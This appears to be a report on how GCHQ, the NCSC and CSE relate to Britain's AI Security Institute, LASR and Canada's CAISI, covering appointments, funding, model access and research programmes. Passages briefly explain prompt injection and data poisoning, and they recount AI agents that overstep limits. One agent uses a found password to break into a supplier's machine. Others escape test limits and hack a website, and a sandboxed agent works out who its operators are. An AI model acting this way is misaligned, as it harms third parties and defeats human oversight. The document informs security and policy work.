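# British and Canadian cyber security agencies in frontier AI security research and testing

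## The agencies, the research bodies and the risks they study

Britain and Canada run public bodies that study the dangers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), and Canada has the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI). None of the three is an intelligence agency, but many of the dangers they study involve computer break-ins, stolen data and hostile states. Much of what each government knows about those subjects is held by its signals intelligence agency, which is the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) in Britain and the Communications Security Establishment (CSE) in Canada. The research bodies draw on that knowledge to different degrees, often through the agencies' public-facing branches, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in Britain and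 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (Cyber Centre).

### Signals agencies and their public-facing centres

A signals agency collects intelligence from communications and electronic systems. Its staff intercept messages, break the codes that protect them and sometimes hack into the computers that hold them. In Britain and Canada, the same agency also protects its own government's communications, on the reasoning that people who know how codes and networks fail are well placed to strengthen them.

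In Britain, section 3 of the *Intelligence Services Act 1994* gives GCHQ two jobs. GCHQ may monitor, make use of or interfere with electromagnetic, acoustic and other emissions, and with the equipment that produces them, a power that covers tampering as well as listening. It also advises on cryptography and the protection of information. Canada's *Communications Security Establishment Act* (2019) likewise makes CSE both the national signals intelligence agency and the technical authority for cyber security. CSE's mandate has five parts: foreign intelligence, cyber security, defensive cyber operations, active cyber operations, and technical help to other federal bodies.

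Most people and companies deal only with the agencies' defensive side. The British government created the NCSC in 2016 by combining parts of GCHQ, MI5 (the domestic security service) and other offices. It publishes guidance, helps victims of cyber attacks recover, and leads the country's defence against hostile states and criminal hackers. The Cyber Centre is the equivalent part of CSE. It is the Canadian federal government's technical lead on cyber security and its single source of advice for officials, infrastructure operators, businesses and the public. Both centres are part of their parent agencies, so an AI researcher who works with the NCSC is working with part of GCHQ. GCHQ and CSE also belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

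### AISI, LASR and CAISI

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to the OECD's policy register, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute has over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It belonged to the science department until July 2026, when the Prime Minister broke up the department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

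The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is a partnership of government, universities and industry. Ministers launched it with public money at a NATO cyber conference in November 2024. LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* lists the partners as the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast, the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for AI and data science), the innovation company Plexal and, without further detail, "HM Government".

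Canada founded CAISI in November 2024. The industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, leads the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, which runs projects for the government and also funds academics through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. Its subjects run from impersonation and fraud with synthetic media to AI systems that hinder human oversight. (An American body, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, happens to share its initials.)

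| Body | Country | Founded | Responsible department | Link to the signals agency | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | UK | 2023 | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | Builds on NCSC expertise; works with the NCSC on incidents involving AI agents | Testing frontier models; research on safeguards and control |
| LASR | UK | 2024 | Shared across government | GCHQ and the NCSC among the government partners | Research on the security of AI systems; bringing the results to market |
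| CAISI | Canada | 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | CSE aims to engage it on model testing | Academic grants; government projects; joint tests with other countries |

The links in the table differ in strength. A ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website committed AISI to working with LASR, with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and with "the national security community", and to building on the NCSC's expertise. The Canadian wording is more tentative. In its AI strategy, Communications Security Establishment Canada names CAISI as one of several bodies it would like to engage as they build up their capacity to test models, which is little evidence of how much the two organisations actually do together.

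### Three risks

The dangers fall into three groups, and the main difference between them is who means harm.

In an attack on a model, an outsider tries to make somebody else's AI system misbehave, leak information or fail. One method is data poisoning, which means tampering with the data a model learns from. The poisoned model may behave normally for months and go wrong only when it encounters a trigger the attacker chose. Another method is prompt injection, which requires no access to the model's training. The attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a document and waits for a model to read it. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart, so an AI office assistant that opens such an email may follow the hidden instructions and forward the user's files to a stranger.

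CSE's own malware detector illustrates what poisoning might do. CSE data scientists built a classifier that spots previously unseen malicious software on government networks and quarantines it. When commercial antivirus products later reach the same verdict on a file, the scientists can use that confirmation to fine-tune the classifier. In a hypothetical attack, an intruder who corrupted those later verdicts could gradually train the classifier to let through any file that carried a certain mark, and its performance on other files would give no warning. That possibility helps explain why people who defend networks with AI worry about the training data as much as about the network.

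Misuse is a different risk, in which the model works as its developer built it but the user means harm. A criminal might ask a model to find weaknesses in a hospital's software and write code that exploits them. Defenders want the same ability. In two British government pilots, frontier models helped to find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A developer therefore cannot remove the ability without also taking it from defenders. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) contains a warning that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

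Developers try to prevent misuse with safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that lead a model to refuse harmful requests or that block its answers. Researchers test safeguards by red-teaming, which means attacking them with permission in every way they can think of and reporting what worked. Safeguards are much weaker protection in an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that the model acquires in training and that determine its behaviour. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model privately, retrain it to drop its refusals, and keep it indefinitely. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed on cyber tasks about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If that pattern lasts, good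 safeguards on a closed model give defenders some months before a model of comparable ability is available without safeguards.

The remaining risk is that an AI agent causes harm nobody intended. An agent is a model with tools and a goal, which works through many steps without a person directing each one. For example, a company might ask an agent to test the security of a single server. If the agent fails to get in but finds a password for a supplier's machine, it might use that machine to reach the server. It would still be pursuing its assigned goal, but it would have broken into a third party's computer without authorisation. Officials call more serious cases "loss of control", which the Cabinet Office describes as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. The NCSC and AISI are working out how the state should respond to incidents involving agents. The government is concerned that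 a major incident could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies it normally plans for.

Real cases will often combine these risks. A prompt injection can make a company's own agent act against the company, and a criminal who uses prompts to bypass a model's safeguards is attacking the model in order to misuse it. It still helps to keep the risks separate, partly because the signals agencies have more experience with some than others. GCHQ and CSE have dealt with hostile outsiders for decades. They have no comparable history with software that goes beyond its instructions on its own, and the AI laboratories may well know more about this than the agencies do.

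The terms "security" and "safety" can be confusing because these bodies use them differently. CSE uses "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from compromise, and "AI safety" to mean keeping a system to the behaviour its developers intended. A glossary at the end of the same strategy extends "safety" to include misuse. British ministers place misuse under "security". The statement on AISI's remit lists chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as AI risks with security implications. LASR's stated purpose covers threats both "to and from AI". A body with "security" in its name may therefore be working to protect AI systems from attack or to protect people from harm involving AI, and readers need to look at its projects to tell which.

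### What a signals agency can add

A good university laboratory can build, train and break AI models, and CSE concedes in its strategy that companies and academics have advantages it may be unable to match. However, such a laboratory usually lacks knowledge of the conditions in which attackers would use the models.

Some of this knowledge is about the attackers themselves. NCSC staff help organisations after an attack and work with intelligence colleagues who track the attackers. CSE reports that hostile states often attack Canadian government networks with custom malware that ordinary antivirus products may miss. Knowing how attackers work can help researchers decide what to test in a frontier model. A foreign intelligence service gains little from a model that can do what its own staff did years ago, but it might gain a great deal from one that sorts through stolen files in a language few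 of its officers read. Academics can guess at such bottlenecks, but an agency that has watched the attackers at work may know what they are.

Signals agencies also break into networks. CSE may take action online against foreign terrorists, criminals and state-sponsored hackers; Communications Security Establishment Canada's *Cyber operations* gives the example of disabling a terrorist group's communication devices. Britain has the National Cyber Force, a joint unit of GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence. People who have done this work can judge whether an attack that a model carried out in a laboratory would succeed on a monitored network. CSE's chief argued more broadly in Communications Security Establishment Canada's *Transition binder for the Honourable David McGuinty, Minister of National Defence* (2025) that when one agency handles intelligence, cyber security and cyber operations, what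 staff learn in one improves the others. The argument is plausible, but the chief was briefing a new minister on the agency's value.

GCHQ and CSE also have experience with undisclosed flaws. Software often contains weaknesses that its maker has not found and so cannot fix. A signals intelligence agency that discovers one can tell the maker, which protects everyone who runs the software, or keep it secret and use it to break into a target's computers. Each agency has a formal procedure for making that choice. AI testers now face a version of it, because a model with serious hacking ability is likely to find real flaws during a test, and someone has to decide whom to tell first and how much to publish.

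The agencies' staff hold security clearances and work in buildings designed to protect secret information. CSE lists its "classified environment" among its offerings to partners at the forefront of the technology, and it runs its own supercomputers. Secure premises matter if a developer is to lend an unreleased model, or if a test result would show how to carry out an attack. CSE also makes some of its work public. Its researchers developed UMAP, a method for turning complicated data into pictures that people can read. They first used it to analyse malware and released the code in 2018. CSE says UMAP has since been downloaded more than 40 million times and cited in over 13,000 studies, including work by epidemiologists on COVID-19.

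A civil institute such as AISI would want this help because few of the machine-learning researchers it can recruit from the leading companies will have broken into a defended government network or traced an intrusion back to a foreign intelligence service. Without people who have done this work, an institute risks measuring whatever is easiest to measure.

Working with these agencies also carries risks. Scientists build trust by publishing, but an agency may need to withhold the details that would let others check a result. Interests can also diverge, because an agency that enters foreign computers benefits when some flaws stay unfixed, and it may regard a model's hacking skill as an asset as well as a hazard. CSE's published goals include exploring how AI can support foreign cyber operations, and the strategy provides for research on the "vulnerabilities and exploitation" of AI systems.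 A civil institute that depends on such a partner might drift towards the questions the partner cares about, or might find that developers and foreign colleagues speak to it less freely. These concerns do not show that any of this has happened at AISI or CAISI. The risks arise because each agency handles both attack and defence, and good intentions on the defensive side would not remove them.

### The evidence and its common limit

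Outsiders can follow this work through public records, such as statutes, ministerial statements and budgets, and through incident reports from developers and officials. They can also draw on laboratory experiments on models and simulated attacks on cyber ranges, which are mock computer networks where testers can practise and measure an intrusion. Governments run some tests jointly and publish the results. The cyber agencies also issue threat assessments, in which they judge present and future dangers but keep some of the underlying intelligence secret. Readers have to take these assessments partly on trust, whereas other researchers can repeat an experiment if they have the model and the method.

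Every kind of evidence leaves out much of the agencies' contribution. The NCSC's *Annual Review 2020* (2020) said that the centre, as part of a national security organisation, could not disclose all its work. The National Cyber Force does not confirm what happens in its operations, on the grounds that doing so would help adversaries build better defences. When Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security in October 2026, they agreed to use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting, according to the joint statement in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). If a published model test does not mention GCHQ or CSE, the agency may have had no part in it or its part may have been secret, and an outside reader usually cannot tell which.

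## How the UK's AI Security Institute came to work with GCHQ and the NCSC

GCHQ's role in any single model test may be secret, but much of its formal connection with AISI is public, and that connection predates the institute. In April 2023 the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary announced a taskforce on the most capable AI models, with £100 million of initial public funding. When its chair, Ian Hogarth, started work that June, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI. Eleven weeks later, the taskforce had an advisory board that included GCHQ's director.

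In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named seven board members. Three came from national security: Anne Keast-Butler of GCHQ, the deputy national security adviser Matt Collins, and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano also joined. Hogarth said the board included both groups because some risks from frontier models fall within national security. The taskforce also began working with Trail of Bits, a private security firm, on the cyber risks of frontier models.

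The government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out three jobs for it: testing advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. Ministers argued in the paper that outsiders could not verify the tests companies ran on their own models, and that only governments could test for national security risks, because the work required "very sensitive knowledge". They wrote that AISI would draw on the defence and national security community for that knowledge, but did not name GCHQ or the NCSC.

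The institute grew quickly. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024), and Keast-Butler was still on its advisory board. Ministers had promised in 2023 to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided that AISI could show it still needed the money. AISI also funds researchers elsewhere, and says its grant funding is more than £15 million.

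### The renaming of February 2025

Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The government issued a press release the same day. On 24 February Kyle explained the decision in a written statement to Parliament and in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons science committee.

The main addition was a criminal misuse team, which would study crime and security problems with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the team would study AI-made images of child sexual abuse, among other subjects, and ways to stop offenders from producing them. In the letter to Onwurah, Kyle (2025) added that he had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed.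 He justified this in his written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), by saying that American companies had led the way on security risks, but Britain needed to scrutinise every model wherever its developer was based.

Otherwise, Kyle presented the decision as a change of name. He said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and he told Parliament that the new name matched priorities its staff had always had. But all three documents excluded bias and freedom of speech from the institute's focus, and Kyle pointed to other DSIT programmes that dealt with bias. In 2023, DSIT had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects that AISI's early tests would probably cover.

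AISI seems to have shifted its focus to security before it changed its name. In May 2024 it reported headline test results under four headings: cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems. Kyle's account therefore fairly described the tests AISI had reported by then, but the renaming ruled out a subject that the founding paper had left open. Critics, including the AI Now Institute in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), saw a turn towards defence.

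It is less clear whether the security partnerships were new. In the press release, the government used the future tense for AISI's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. Ten days later Kyle told Onwurah that the two bodies already collaborated closely on assessing "dual-use" scientific capabilities, meaning knowledge that can serve both civilian science and weapons. He also used the present tense for AISI's work with LASR and the NCSC. Some of these ties probably existed before Munich, and the announcement gave them more prominence. Hogarth spoke of a "deepening partnership" with the national security community.

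Kyle also used "security" to cover more than human enemies. In both documents of 24 February, he cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by Bengio, on the possibility of harm from the models themselves.

### Adam Beaumont's year in charge

About seven months after the renaming, Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, became the institute's interim director, replacing Oliver Ilott. The news came out when AISI confirmed the appointment after Transformer, a publication about AI policy, asked about it. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Beaumont had taken over the month before. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, covered the same news on 24 October 2025, so Beaumont probably started in September.

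Official pages support the report. The UK government's biography, *Adam Beaumont*, lists both his GCHQ and AISI posts. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) wrote that he had joined "only a few months ago". He was still interim director in May 2026, when a reporter interviewed him for The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

Beaumont left in August 2026 to return to a previous position at GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). His successor is Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and long-standing government adviser who had helped set up the institute. Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time. UKTN presented Burnikell as a newcomer from DSIT, but his official UK government biography, *Nate Burnikell*, says his work on AI safety began with the 2023 taskforce and that he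 has led AISI's research and evaluation teams. De Zoete is the director as of December 2026, although AISI's website calls the pair its "Directors".

Beaumont's appointment is the most visible tie between AISI and GCHQ. Transformer expected it to cement AISI's focus on national security, while Hersey saw it as a step away from safety. The evidence from his time in office is more mixed. The Star found AISI staff studying whether models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour, which is a safety question by almost any definition. Beaumont was also interim director for less than a year, so he may have had little time to redirect research that others had planned.

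### The documented channels

Beaumont's post was one of several connections between AISI and the signals agency. The table lists those for which there is public evidence.

| Channel | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory board | GCHQ's director was a member in September 2023 and May 2024 | Frontier AI Taskforce; AI Security Institute |
| Advice on tests | Ministers planned to use national security expertise in testing (2023) and to build on the NCSC's expertise (2025) | DSIT; Kyle |
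| Shared publications | AISI published work with the NCSC on how defenders can use frontier models | AI Security Institute |
| Planning for incidents | AISI and the NCSC are working on the response to incidents involving AI agents (October 2026) | Cabinet Office |
| Senior staff | GCHQ's former chief AI officer ran AISI from 2025 to 2026, then returned to GCHQ | Transformer; UKTN |

Ministers said they intended to use the agencies' knowledge, but neither the founding paper nor the three renaming documents name a test that GCHQ or NCSC staff helped to design.

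Those four documents also contain nothing about NCSC support for AISI's own security. Such support would make sense, because AISI works with unreleased models and the NCSC advises the rest of government on protecting its systems. One reminder of the need came from an experiment that AISI described in April 2026. Staff ran an open-source agent inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite their precautions, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

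The secondment arrangements on record are with organisations other than GCHQ and the NCSC. In 2023 DSIT thanked companies and civil society groups that had offered to lend staff, and in 2024 AISI announced staff exchanges with its Canadian counterpart. Beaumont's move from GCHQ and back resembles a secondment, but neither AISI nor the press reports called it one.

### From September to December 2026

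Soon after Beaumont left, Jade Leung, AISI's best-known technical leader, also changed jobs. She had been its chief technology officer since 2024 and also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI since August 2025. She gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She instead became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a Prime Minister's body that leads wider government work on AI and is separate from the 2023 taskforce that became AISI. She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

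On 12 October the Cabinet Office, AISI, the NCSC and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport jointly announced measures against AI risks. The government would extend its use of frontier models to find weaknesses in its own systems. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a central monitoring service had already helped cut the time needed to fix such weaknesses from 50 days to eight (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Ministers would also consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses.

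The measures gave AISI new kinds of work. Its planning with the NCSC for incidents involving AI agents is closer to emergency management than to the testing, research and information-sharing that ministers founded it to do. In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) also promised AISI a significant role in shaping international technical standards.

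On 29 November de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. Their four-page letter (AI Security Institute, 2026) went up on GOV.UK the next day, and Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister. The directors report that AI companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development, according to a transcript published by Byrne, a committee member, in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). They are highly uncertain how far this will go, and they believe, also with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. They also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that these would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns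 AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The two passages Burnham read out concern AI development itself and do not mention hostile states or criminals. Twenty-one months after the institute's name change, AISI's leaders were still using their access to the Prime Minister to raise a central worry of AI safety research. Alongside their warning, Burnham told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined.

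The Prime Minister responded by creating a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offering AISI's expertise to other countries, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The Prime Minister's Office did not say how much of this money would go to AISI.

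### AISI's department

AISI has moved to the Cabinet Office, but its outdated website footer still places it in DSIT. The footer appears even on the page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which lists both as directors. Documents from after the July 2026 reorganisation confirm the move. The Cabinet Office announced Leung's new posts, and Narayan (2026) wrote to MPs about AI regulation from its Whitehall address.

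Narayan also holds a post at the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which adds to the confusion. The arrangement also complicates scrutiny, because the Commons committee that has pressed AISI hardest this autumn formally oversees the business department. Its chair, Liam Byrne, complained to de Zoete on 7 September that the committee had asked in July to meet AISI and had waited almost two months for a reply. Byrne noted that AISI then proposed a date when Parliament would not be sitting (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

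### Access without legal powers

AISI can ask a company for a model but cannot compel it to provide one. DSIT stated in 2023 that the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. Its access rested on a pledge that leading AI companies had made to the taskforce and that the government hoped they would extend to AISI. No Act of Parliament gives AISI a right to inspect models, and it does not gain one by working with GCHQ, whose own powers are statutory.

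AISI had used voluntary access to test over 30 models by October 2025, according to Narayan (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence*. In August 2026, Narayan called Britain's access to models before release "really, really unique" and said only the United States had the same, ITPro reported in *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*.

The access has also been fragile. Computer Weekly reported that in 2024 MPs on the science committee were concerned by suggestions that AISI had been unable to get unreleased models. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and Burnham then faced questions about the report in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Muncaster wrote that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the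 United States from using such models. By 12 October AISI had resumed its tests, including those of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. British access therefore depends on the US government as well as on the companies. A British law might help AISI get models from a reluctant developer, but it would be less useful against an American ban.

Ministers have moved slowly towards legislation. In July 2025 an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and Lloyd of Effra (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, said much the same in the House of Lords that October. By August 2026 Narayan was willing to consider compulsory testing before deployment if necessary. Pressure increased after OpenAI agents escaped their test limits in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts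 AI models. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

Byrne's committee concluded in November that they were not. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of a statutory right of access to models, compulsory incident reporting and a power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. It also notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when a public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's own. AISI could find a serious danger in a model, tell the developer and the government, and have no power to delay the release.

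### Formal ties and actual decisions

Documents like these are good evidence of appointments, formal partnerships, ministers' stated aims and the official chain of command. In 2023 Hogarth reported to the Prime Minister and the science secretary, DSIT's senior civil servant was accountable for the taskforce's spending, and ministers answered to Parliament. GCHQ's director sat on the advisory board but had no place in that chain, so GCHQ's role on paper was to advise while ministers made the decisions.

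An adviser can still have great influence if nobody else has seen the intelligence behind the advice. If GCHQ told AISI that a hostile state was trying to automate a particular kind of attack, AISI's staff would have good reason to test for it but little means of checking the claim. A list of board members does not show how often that happens, or who makes the final decision on which models AISI tests first and which results it withholds. Minutes of the board's meetings, requests between the agencies, or candid accounts from former staff would be better evidence.

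## The Laboratory for AI Security Research: partners, money and programme

GCHQ and the NCSC are partners in the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), whereas GCHQ's director advised AISI as a member of its board. The Cabinet Office minister Pat McFadden announced LASR on 25 November 2024, at NATO's cyber defence conference in London. In his speech, published as *Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster's speech to the NATO Cyber Defence Conference*, he placed it "at the University of Oxford". LASR (2024) quoted the announcement on its website but cut the reference to Oxford. LASR is a funding programme with no single site, so the cut was sensible. The programme connects researchers in Oxford, Belfast and elsewhere with government agencies and companies.

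In December, after ministers had launched the programme, an MP asked whether it would be running in time to inform the government's Strategic Defence Review. Doughty (2024), replying for the Foreign Office in *Laboratory for AI Security Research*, said it had "only just started its work", but did not answer the question about the review.

### Public money and the "catalytic" model

LASR started with £8.22 million from the Integrated Security Fund, which more than 20 departments and agencies use for work against threats to national security. Sims reported in Security Matters at the time that the government called the model "catalytic", meaning that public money would come first and companies would add to it.

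The *Integrated Security Fund annual report 2024 to 2025* (2025) includes the same word among the fund's principles. A programme tries out an approach, and if it works, a department can adopt it on a larger scale. Some programmes, especially in cyber security, have also attracted private money. LASR therefore began as something closer to a trial than to a permanent institution. The fund allocates its money one year at a time, whereas AISI had a conditional promise of funding to the end of the decade.

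For 2024–25, departments and existing programmes bid to a unit in the Cabinet Office's National Security Secretariat for money from the fund that supports LASR. Ministers on the National Security Council agreed the allocations, and the Prime Minister approved them. Cabinet Office ministers answer to Parliament for the fund, and the responsible official is the deputy national security adviser for international affairs. There is no comparable public account of who chooses LASR's research projects.

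In May 2025, McFadden (2025) promised an extra £7 million for LASR's research "over the next financial year" in *Cyber is a poster child for growth*. The 2025–26 financial year had begun a month earlier, so he could have meant that year or the next. With the earlier announcement, the total is about £15.2 million. By comparison, AISI and its fellow funders offered over £15 million in a single grant programme on misaligned AI (systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend), according to Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*.

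The size of industry's contribution is harder to establish. Early in 2025 LASR asked companies interested in sponsoring the partnership to get in touch by 31 March. Cisco, the American maker of networking equipment, joined that May as its first technology partner. Cisco's *Building Trustworthy AI* (2025) lists the company's contributions as strategic insight, "investment alignment", support for innovation challenges and help in showing off new products. It gives no sum, so Cisco may be contributing mainly staff time and equipment.

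### The partners

At the launch, Sims listed ten LASR partners: GCHQ, the NCSC, the Foreign Office, DSIT, Dstl, AISI, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and Plexal. LASR also planned to work with other countries, starting with the Five Eyes and NATO allies.

The public record is weakest on the government partners. Plexal, in *Director GCHQ joins LASR roundtable on resilience and commercial potential* (2025), called GCHQ "a key strategic partner" without describing its work. GCHQ and the NCSC take part in the collaboration with Cisco, and at least one research question in the Turing Institute's wider AI security programme came from NCSC guidance. But no published source gives the number of staff either agency has assigned to LASR or describes any data they have shared with it.

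The Foreign Office answered for LASR in Parliament in December 2024. It also spent about 81% of the Integrated Security Fund's money in 2024–25, and the Foreign Secretary is the minister responsible for GCHQ. The Foreign Office would therefore be a natural route for LASR's funding, although the fund's accounts do not confirm this. DSIT's part seems to be mainly policy. Vallance (2025), in *Laboratory for AI Security Research*, told the House of Lords that the department was working with partners to understand how AI threatens national security and using what it learned to shape policy. The contribution of Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, is unclear. It is on the launch list but not the one in the University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership*.

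The defence and national security programme at the Alan Turing Institute, one of LASR's academic partners, does its own research and commissions more from universities in Britain and close allied countries. This work includes finding weaknesses in AI models, detecting interference with them, and building safeguards against malicious use. McFadden said that by May 2025 LASR had funded a team of nine researchers at the institute and work at eight other universities, including Lancaster and Queen's Belfast.

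Oxford mainly contributes people. Five departments (computer science, engineering science, mathematics, physics and statistics) support a first group of ten doctoral students, who study the security of AI and machine learning. David De Roure, a professor of e-research, is the university's academic director for LASR. Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, which studies countries' readiness for cyber threats, covers AI supply chains and national preparedness. The centre publicly showcased LASR projects at side events of its AI conference in autumn 2025, according to its *Executive Summary GCSCC AI Cybersecurity Conference*.

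Queen's University Belfast takes part through its Centre for Secure Information Technologies, which already worked with companies to turn cyber security research into products. The centre planned to add a workshop for AI and cyber security projects. In Plexal's *LASR work commences*, the centre's deputy director, Paul Miller, named two existing lines of research. One is on malware detectors that attackers cannot easily fool, a problem close to the one CSE faces with its own classifier. The other applies formal verification, or mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified, to the AI models in self-driving vehicles.

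Plexal, based at the Here East campus in London, runs the industry side of LASR and calls itself the laboratory's "front door for industry". It has organised start-up programmes and evening events called LASR Lates, and has set up a shared workspace in Stratford, east London. One LASR Lates event, in Cheltenham, where GCHQ has its headquarters, brought together academics, investors and company executives.

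### From an agency's problem to a product

The Alan Turing Institute's *Defence & Security Grand Challenge* (2024), a call for proposals from August 2024, is the best public source on how a government problem becomes a university project. It predates LASR by three months and does not mention it, but the part of the institute that issued it now handles the institute's share of LASR. That part was already running a multi-year AI security programme "working closely with UK Government agencies" at the time of the call, so the process under LASR is probably similar.

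One of the questions came from the NCSC's advice that developers record what goes into an AI system and watch for changes in what comes out, so that they can spot an attack. Through its programme, the institute had already studied how to do this using only inputs and outputs. It now wanted to know what else a defender could detect with full access to the model, for example by recording the activity of its artificial neurons. An answer could improve both the NCSC's guidance and the monitoring tools that companies sell.

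The institute offered between £50,000 and £200,000 for each project. Most projects would last three to six months, and all had to finish by 31 March 2025. Extensions were possible, but the institute didn't promise further funding. It wanted a theorist to lead each team and preferred analytical solutions to experimental results. It also encouraged researchers to report dead ends, which academics often leave unpublished. Such reports are valuable to an agency that has to decide which defences to pursue. However, six months is a short time to prove anything new about large neural networks, and Oxford's doctoral places are better suited to questions that take longer to answer. LASR's opportunities page listed no open doctoral places in 2026.

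The next step is to find companies that can build something. In 2025 Plexal and Cisco ran a ten-week programme for small firms on the security of AI agents. LASR (2025) set them three problems:

- Agents from different organisations need a way to find and identify one another. Without it, an impostor could join a network of agents and collect information meant for a trusted one.
- An agent that looks up company documents before it answers should retrieve only what it has permission to see, and nobody should be able to tamper with those documents or read them during processing.
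- The platforms that run agents need security tools of their own, since existing products do not fully cover shared memory stores, message systems and the software that coordinates the agents.

The firms received funding, mentoring, access to tools, a secure testbed and space at LASR's London hub. LASR listed further calls in 2026. The calls on agents and on AI infrastructure closed in early March, and one on supply chains closed in July.

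LASR hosted a roundtable on the difficulty of finding buyers for AI security products at the 2025 RSA Conference, a large security industry event in San Francisco. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, took part. According to Plexal, investment in AI security was nearly doubling each year, but few organisations were using the resulting products. The group wanted companies to learn sooner what national security agencies needed, and suggested that governments create demand through their own purchasing and through technical standards. Plexal has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it also helps explain why GCHQ's director attended, since organisations can follow the agency's advice to use good defences much more easily if companies sell them.

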